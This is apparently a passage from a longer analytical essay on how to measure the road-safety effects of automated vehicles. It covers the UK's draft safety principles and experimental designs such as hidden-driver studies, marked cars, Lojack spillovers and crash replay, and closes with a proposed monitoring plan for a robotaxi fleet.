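Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better because of them "than it would otherwise be". The second aim concerns the effect of the rollout on the whole country.

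The first aim is about how the vehicles themselves drive. The second is about the overall effect of the rollout, including any change in how everyone else drives and any extra traffic, so a fleet could achieve the first aim without achieving the second.

The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026. In the consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport infers the second aim from the first. It argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will be that safe collectively, and road safety will improve overall. It reasons that such drivers are safer than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

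That reasoning is sound but covers only the direct part of the overall effect. The conclusion follows only if the spillover onto human drivers is zero or small, and if automated miles replace miles that people would otherwise have driven.

Both assumptions matter more for a vehicle that only just meets the standard than for one with Waymo's record. Suppose careful and competent drivers crash 30% less often than average. A fleet that matched them and drove 2% of the example city's miles would prevent 24 crashes a year, compared with 64 for a fleet with Waymo's record. A 0.6% rise in human drivers' crash rate would cancel that benefit, compared with 1.6% for the safer fleet. If more than 30% of the fleet's miles were additional traffic, crashes would rise even with no change in human driving.

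The department cites Waymo's figures as evidence that automated vehicles can already be safer than the average driver. The figures support the first aim much better than the second. The document states that the fleet "caused an 85% reduction in serious injury crashes", but this figure compares the fleet's crash rate with a benchmark for human drivers and doesn't measure the change in any city's crashes.

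Human reactions come up once, when a respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that a standard above careful and competent might make human drivers more aggressive if they found the automated vehicles too cautious. The draft partly addresses such reactions with a principle that vehicles should behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly. Another principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Before authorising a vehicle, officials can test whether it signals clearly, but not whether a future fleet will improve road safety.

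### Why the draft sets no numerical target

Some people suggested a target such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or safety similar to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The department declined for several reasons. Great Britain has no self-driving vehicles at scale, and early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to set because risk varies between types of road, official statistics may not cover all collisions, and some police forces have had problems with their data. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

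The power calculation strongly supports the department on the second aim, because nobody could check a numerical target for national road safety for years. On the first aim, the argument about data is weaker once vehicles are in service. At the example city's crash rates, a fleet that crashed 30% less often than human drivers would need to drive about 20 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. That is far more than a small pilot would drive, but Waymo has driven more than ten times as far. A target for serious injuries would take much longer to check, because they are rarer.

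Choosing a benchmark is harder than the document suggests, because the two aims need different ones. Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. Crash records seldom show how many miles such people drive. The second aim requires comparing the roads with how they would have been without automated vehicles, including the drunk drivers on them.

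### The yearly report

The Act also requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year. According to the draft, the monitoring will assess how far both aims are being met. The department hasn't yet decided which measures to use.

Comparing a city's totals with earlier years would be badly misleading. The government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% from 2022–2024 levels by 2035, which would take a fall of about 8% a year. In the example city, robotaxis with 2% of the miles reduce crashes by 1.6%, a fifth of one year's planned fall. Deaths and serious injuries will drop sharply if the government's strategy works, whether or not automated vehicles help, and could rise if it fails, even if the vehicles make the roads safer.

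Each report could give good evidence on the vehicles' own crash rate within a few years. On the second aim, the estimate will probably be a wide range that includes zero for some time. The department could narrow it by recording where and when the vehicles operate, and by comparing districts where they are common with similar districts they haven't reached. Since Britain has no large fleets yet, it can still collect data on how people drive before the vehicles arrive, which is no longer possible in Phoenix or San Francisco.

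The principles are not final. The law firm Lewis Silkin gives September 9, 2026 as the consultation's closing date. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026), the minister who announced the consultation, expected to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve the statement, and the Act doesn't allow the government to authorise any vehicle until the statement is in force. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) still described it as a draft in late November. Salisbury also reports that the transport minister Justin Madders told MPs on November 25 that regulators would keep monitoring automated vehicles once they were on the road.

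## Experiments that isolate why behaviour changed

A regulator that measures the overall effect of a rollout still doesn't know what people reacted to. Drivers may follow a robotaxi closely because it brakes smoothly, or because they know a computer is driving and trust it. A judge may release more people because an algorithm recommends it, or because the printout draws attention to a clean record. The right response depends on the cause. A company can change how its cars drive or look, but a reaction to novelty will probably fade on its own.

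### Varying appearance and driving style separately

To separate a car's identity from its conduct, researchers can vary the two independently. Suppose drivers leave these average gaps, in seconds, behind four kinds of car (the numbers are invented):

| | Drives like a person | Drives like an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Looks automated | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Smooth driving alone shortens the gap by 0.2 seconds, and an automated appearance alone shortens it by 0.1. Together they shorten it by 0.5, so people react more strongly to smooth driving when the car looks automated. A study that compared only robotaxis with ordinary cars would find the 0.5-second reduction but couldn't show what caused it.

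In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) used this design in a driving simulator. They fitted a standard model in which a driver at steady speed v wants a gap of about s₀ + vT, where s₀ is the distance kept when stopped and T is the time headway. Overall, both s₀ and T were smaller behind automated cars.

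The same approach works for advice. In Dane County, the judge got the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record together, so the experiment can't show which of them affected the judge's decisions. A court could randomly assign each case one of three printouts: the record alone, the record with the scores, or the record with both the scores and the recommendation. It could also vary whether the printout attributes the recommendation to an algorithm.

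### Ordinary cars with a hidden driver

Researchers can make an ordinary car look driverless by dressing the driver as a car seat. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues did this at Stanford University, adding fake sensors and stickers labelling the car autonomous. They filmed 67 people who encountered it at a crosswalk or a traffic circle, and interviewed 30, of whom 87% thought the car was driving itself.

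Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on a day when the driver deliberately stopped late and then crept forward. One pedestrian said they would have been angry with a human driver for this but were more forgiving of an automated car. The study had no comparison with a visible driver, so it can't show how much the car's driverless appearance changed the way people crossed. It was also small and took place on a campus in Silicon Valley. Two cases in 67 would be roughly consistent with a true avoidance rate of 10%.

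Li, Currano and colleagues, in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, later used a hidden driver in a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands. Pedestrians behaved differently around the car. Groups looked at it for longer than lone pedestrians did, but looked at a normal car for less time. Looking longer could mean caution or curiosity, and it doesn't show that anyone crossed more safely.

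*Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) describes an experiment that separates the effect of seeing an empty driver's seat from the effect of believing that a computer is driving. Cyclists passed the same car eight times, and in half of the encounters a seat costume hid the driver so that the seat looked empty. Before the last four encounters, the researchers told the cyclists that the car could drive itself. If the empty seat has a larger effect after that, the information may be responsible. But practice may also be responsible, because every cyclist got the information halfway through.

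Hidden-driver studies also assume that the driver's costume doesn't affect the driving, but a person who looks through mesh and steers from the bottom of the wheel may well drive more cautiously. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* avoided most of this problem, because the same professional driver stayed visible throughout and only moved their hands lower on the wheel when the car was supposed to be automated. A fake sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker also made the car look automated. The 18 drivers therefore probably accepted shorter gaps in front of the car because it appeared to be automated. However, they lowered a hand to show which gaps they would accept, and never pulled out. Positive information about automated cars also led them to drive closer, which suggests that the effect of appearing automated depends on what people have heard.

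### Marked and unmarked cars

The reverse experiment uses an automated car that people can't recognise as automated. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (2020), Zhao, Wang and colleagues had 10 drivers make 14 runs each behind automated and human-driven cars. When the automated car was recognisable, some drivers followed it differently from a human-driven car, depending on whether they trusted the technology. When it looked ordinary, their driving did not differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that drivers respond to their own trust rather than to how the car drives.

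That conclusion is too strong for 10 drivers. Reddy and colleagues describe another field experiment, analysed by Mahdinia and colleagues, in which drivers couldn't tell whether the car ahead was following an automated or a human speed pattern. When it followed the automated pattern, the drivers' speed varied about 19% less and their acceleration about 24% less. That experiment was just as small, but it suggests that the way an automated car drives can affect the drivers behind it even when they don't recognise it as automated.

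A larger test of marking took place on Maryland highways in 2019. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) report the results for NHTSA in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*. They used a Cadillac with either no signs or "self-driving" signs plus another sign indicating that the automation was on or off. The driver either drove manually or used the car's partial automation, which gave six combinations of signs and driving mode.

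People stared at the marked car, photographed it and were slower to pass it. Drivers alongside were also more likely to change lanes. But there was no significant difference in how often drivers tailgated it or cut in close in front. The shorter gaps that drivers left when cutting in front of Waymo's cars may therefore result more from how a Waymo drives than from how it looks, although a Cadillac driven by a person is an imperfect substitute for a robotaxi.

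Drivers tailgated less when the sign said the automation was on than when it said the automation was off. The car looked almost identical in both cases, so they seem to have responded to the sign's message and not just to an odd-looking car. I wouldn't put much weight on this one result, because the study compared many behaviours and some differences would appear by chance.

Some production cars may soon make this experiment easy. Mercedes-Benz has tested exterior lamps that show when a car is driving itself. Software could turn such lamps on for a random half of automated trips, and the car would otherwise look and drive the same. *ADS Marker Lamps* reports that the lamps caused no unnecessary risk to other road users in Germany or the United States, though this is a manufacturer's finding about its own product.

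### Protection that nobody can see

If people can't tell which units have a treatment, they can react only to its general presence or to something a treated unit visibly does.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police track it after a theft. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has Lojack, so a thief is as likely to steal a car with it as one without. But thieves who know that some cars have it may steal fewer cars overall, including those without it.

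Lojack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and spread to 12 markets by the end of 1994. According to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides, the data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, along with local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. Five years after Lojack arrived in an area, only about 2% of cars had it. The slides show why so few could matter. If 3% of cars have the device, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one of them (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), and that car can lead the police to the workshop.

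Car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after Lojack arrived, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three Lojack devices in central cities prevented one theft a year. Other crimes hardly changed, so a general improvement in policing is a less likely explanation.

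The city figures probably overstate Lojack's effect. The lecture slides give an average of 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 people in cities with Lojack. If there was one car for every two people and 2% of cars had the device, a city of 100,000 people would have 1,000 devices. These would prevent about 330 of its 1,800 thefts, or 18%. Boston's larger fall in thefts may also have had other causes, or more cars there may have had Lojack.

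Comparing theft rates for cars with and without Lojack would show no benefit, because the device reduces theft of both equally. NBER reports that the owner and their insurer get less than 10% of the total benefit, mostly from police recovering the stolen car sooner and in better condition.

The result was different in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars to avoid. Ford installed Lojack in particular new models in four states, and its dealers advertised it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the programme. The net reduction was therefore about 97 thefts a year, which counting only the protected cars would overstate by nearly a quarter.

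The two programmes differed in coverage as well as visibility. In Mexico every new car of certain models had the device, while in the United States only a scattered few cars did. The contrast still fits the theory well. Emergency braking resembles the American case because other drivers usually can't tell in advance which cars have it, though they can react when a car brakes suddenly or become less careful because they know many cars brake automatically. Robotaxis are closer to the Mexican case because other drivers can recognise them.

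### Switching the AI off to measure skill

For professionals who use an AI, the equivalent experiment is to take it away for a planned period. Comparing their error rates with and without the AI shows how much it helps now. To find out whether their unassisted work has got worse, evaluators also need their error rates from before they started using the AI. The Polish colonoscopy study had such a baseline.

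Keeping the AI off for longer can help distinguish lapses of attention from lost skill. Doctors who do badly on the first day without it but are back to normal within a week probably had a lapse of attention, while those who are still worse after a month may have lost skill. Doctors who are warned in advance can concentrate harder, so a planned off period may miss errors that would occur in a sudden outage.

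Measuring the baseline doesn't deprive patients of the AI's help, because the AI isn't available yet. Periods with the AI switched off after adoption are harder to justify. In the earlier clinic example, detecting the rise in unassisted errors from 10% to 11% would take about 15,000 visits before adoption and another 15,000 after. Doctors made errors in only 8% of visits with the AI, so switching it off for the later 15,000 visits would lead to about 450 more serious errors.

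A hospital could test doctors on recorded cases, once before adopting the AI and again every few months. This puts no patient at risk, and using cases of the same difficulty each time makes the results easier to compare. But people may try harder in a test than in their ordinary work, so these tests are better at detecting lost skill than lost attention.

### People who refuse to work without the tool

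Off periods also fail if people won't take part. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gives the best account of this (METR, 2026). Its evidence is about productivity and not directly about safety, but the design problem is the same.

In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to finish tasks. It began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

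By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

The ten developers who returned from the earlier study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

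This bias can be large. Suppose AI cuts completion time by 10% on 70 tasks and by 80% on another 30, and all 100 take equally long without it. The average saving is 31%, but if developers hold back the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the condition. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from choosing tasks this way, but even more developers might refuse to join.

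In a hospital, the doctors who depend most on an AI would presumably be the most likely to avoid sessions without it, so results from the remaining doctors would underestimate the loss of skill. If doctors also postponed difficult cases until the AI was available, their unassisted work would look even better. Evaluators should therefore record who refuses and which cases are postponed, and agree on the periods without the AI before anyone relies on it.

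### Replaying crashes with a different driver

In counterfactual simulation, which needs no volunteers, researchers reconstruct a real crash, replace one of the human drivers with an automated driving system, and keep everything else the same.

Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) when another driver runs a red light 30 metres ahead. The human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and covers 22.5 metres in that time. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs another 16 metres to stop but has only 7.5, so it hits the other car at about 39 km/h. An automated system that reacts in half a second stops after about 24 metres, 6 metres short of the other car.

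In this case, the simulation gives good evidence that faster braking would have prevented the crash. The road, the weather and the other driver's mistake are identical in both versions, and the other driver ran the light before having any chance to respond to the automated car. The result also can't be due to careful people buying automated cars or to the cars being driven on easy roads.

Suppose a third car was following close behind. The automated car brakes a second earlier than the human did, but the third driver in the recording is responding to the human's braking, so a fixed replay can't show whether that driver would have stopped in time. A replay is even less reliable when another driver turns across the automated car's path, because that driver might have waited for a human driver, or taken a smaller gap in front of a car they expected to yield.

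Researchers can replace the recording with a model of how people respond, but the answer then depends on the model. Reddy and colleagues found that most simulations of mixed traffic assume people drive around automated cars as they do around human-driven ones. They found only two that changed the human model. Both had people leave more room behind automated cars, but participants in Reddy and colleagues' own experiment left less.

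Replaying crashes also leaves out journeys on which nothing went wrong. If an automated system would have prevented 80 of a city's 100 recorded crashes but caused 30 new ones in encounters that humans handled safely, the estimate from the simulation would be 80 fewer crashes, when the net benefit would be 50.

### A measurement plan for a robotaxi fleet in a new city

The plan proposed below combines these methods with the group designs and staggered rollouts discussed earlier. It needs the operator's cooperation, and someone other than the operator should hold the data.

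For a year before the fleet's cars appear, the city films traffic at about 100 junctions spread across the planned service area, the rest of the city and two comparison cities. Software measures near-misses and the gaps drivers leave to the car ahead. Rahmani and colleagues calculated suitable measures for all-way stops, including the hardest braking a driver needed and the time between one car leaving the point where two paths cross and the other arriving there. The baseline year can also show whether junctions with more near-misses have more crashes. If they don't, a later change in near-misses would be weak evidence of a change in safety.

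The operator then tests its cars on a fixed set of routes, choosing at random for each trip between four set-ups:

1. An ordinary car of the same model, driven by a person
2. A robotaxi with its sensors, driven by a person
3. The same robotaxi driving itself, with a person at the wheel who appears to be driving
4. The same robotaxi driving itself with the driver's seat empty

Every car carries the same front and rear cameras. The difference between set-ups 1 and 2 is the effect of the robotaxi's appearance, the difference between 2 and 3 is the effect of its driving, and the difference between 3 and 4 is the effect of the empty driver's seat. Set-up 4 can't start until the operator has permission to run without a driver, and the other three should continue alongside it so that all four can be compared over the same months.

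For the first year of service, the city randomly assigns each zone no robotaxis, a few or many. Each zone with robotaxis also has randomly chosen weeks without service. If people drive normally again in those weeks, they were reacting to the robotaxis around them. If they don't, they have probably formed a habit. The operator also invites passengers by lottery, so a travel survey can compare people invited early with people still waiting.

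| Part of the plan | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Fleet's crash rate against human drivers on the same streets | Direct effect |
| Junction cameras before and after launch, compared with other cities | Spillover onto human driving |
| Four test set-ups | Reactions to appearance, driving style and the empty seat |
| Zones with different numbers of robotaxis | How spillover changes with the deployment level |
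| Weeks without service | Carryover |
| Log of no-contact events | Spillover close to robotaxis |
| Invitation lottery | Car travel added by the service |
| City crash totals against other cities | Overall effect, if it is large |

The no-contact log uses robotaxis and junction cameras to record every crash or near-miss between other road users within 100 metres of a robotaxi. The log needs a control group because some of these events would have happened anyway. In the earlier city example, drivers near robotaxis would have 320 crashes a year even if they ignored the robotaxis. The junction cameras can provide the control group by counting the same kinds of events at the same junctions and times of day when no robotaxi is nearby.

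The zones are the weakest part of the plan, because drivers who carry habits from one zone to another would make the spillover look too small. Operators may also refuse to leave parts of a city unserved for a year. The comparison with other cities would still detect a habit that had spread to every zone. The four test set-ups need only a few cars and a few months.
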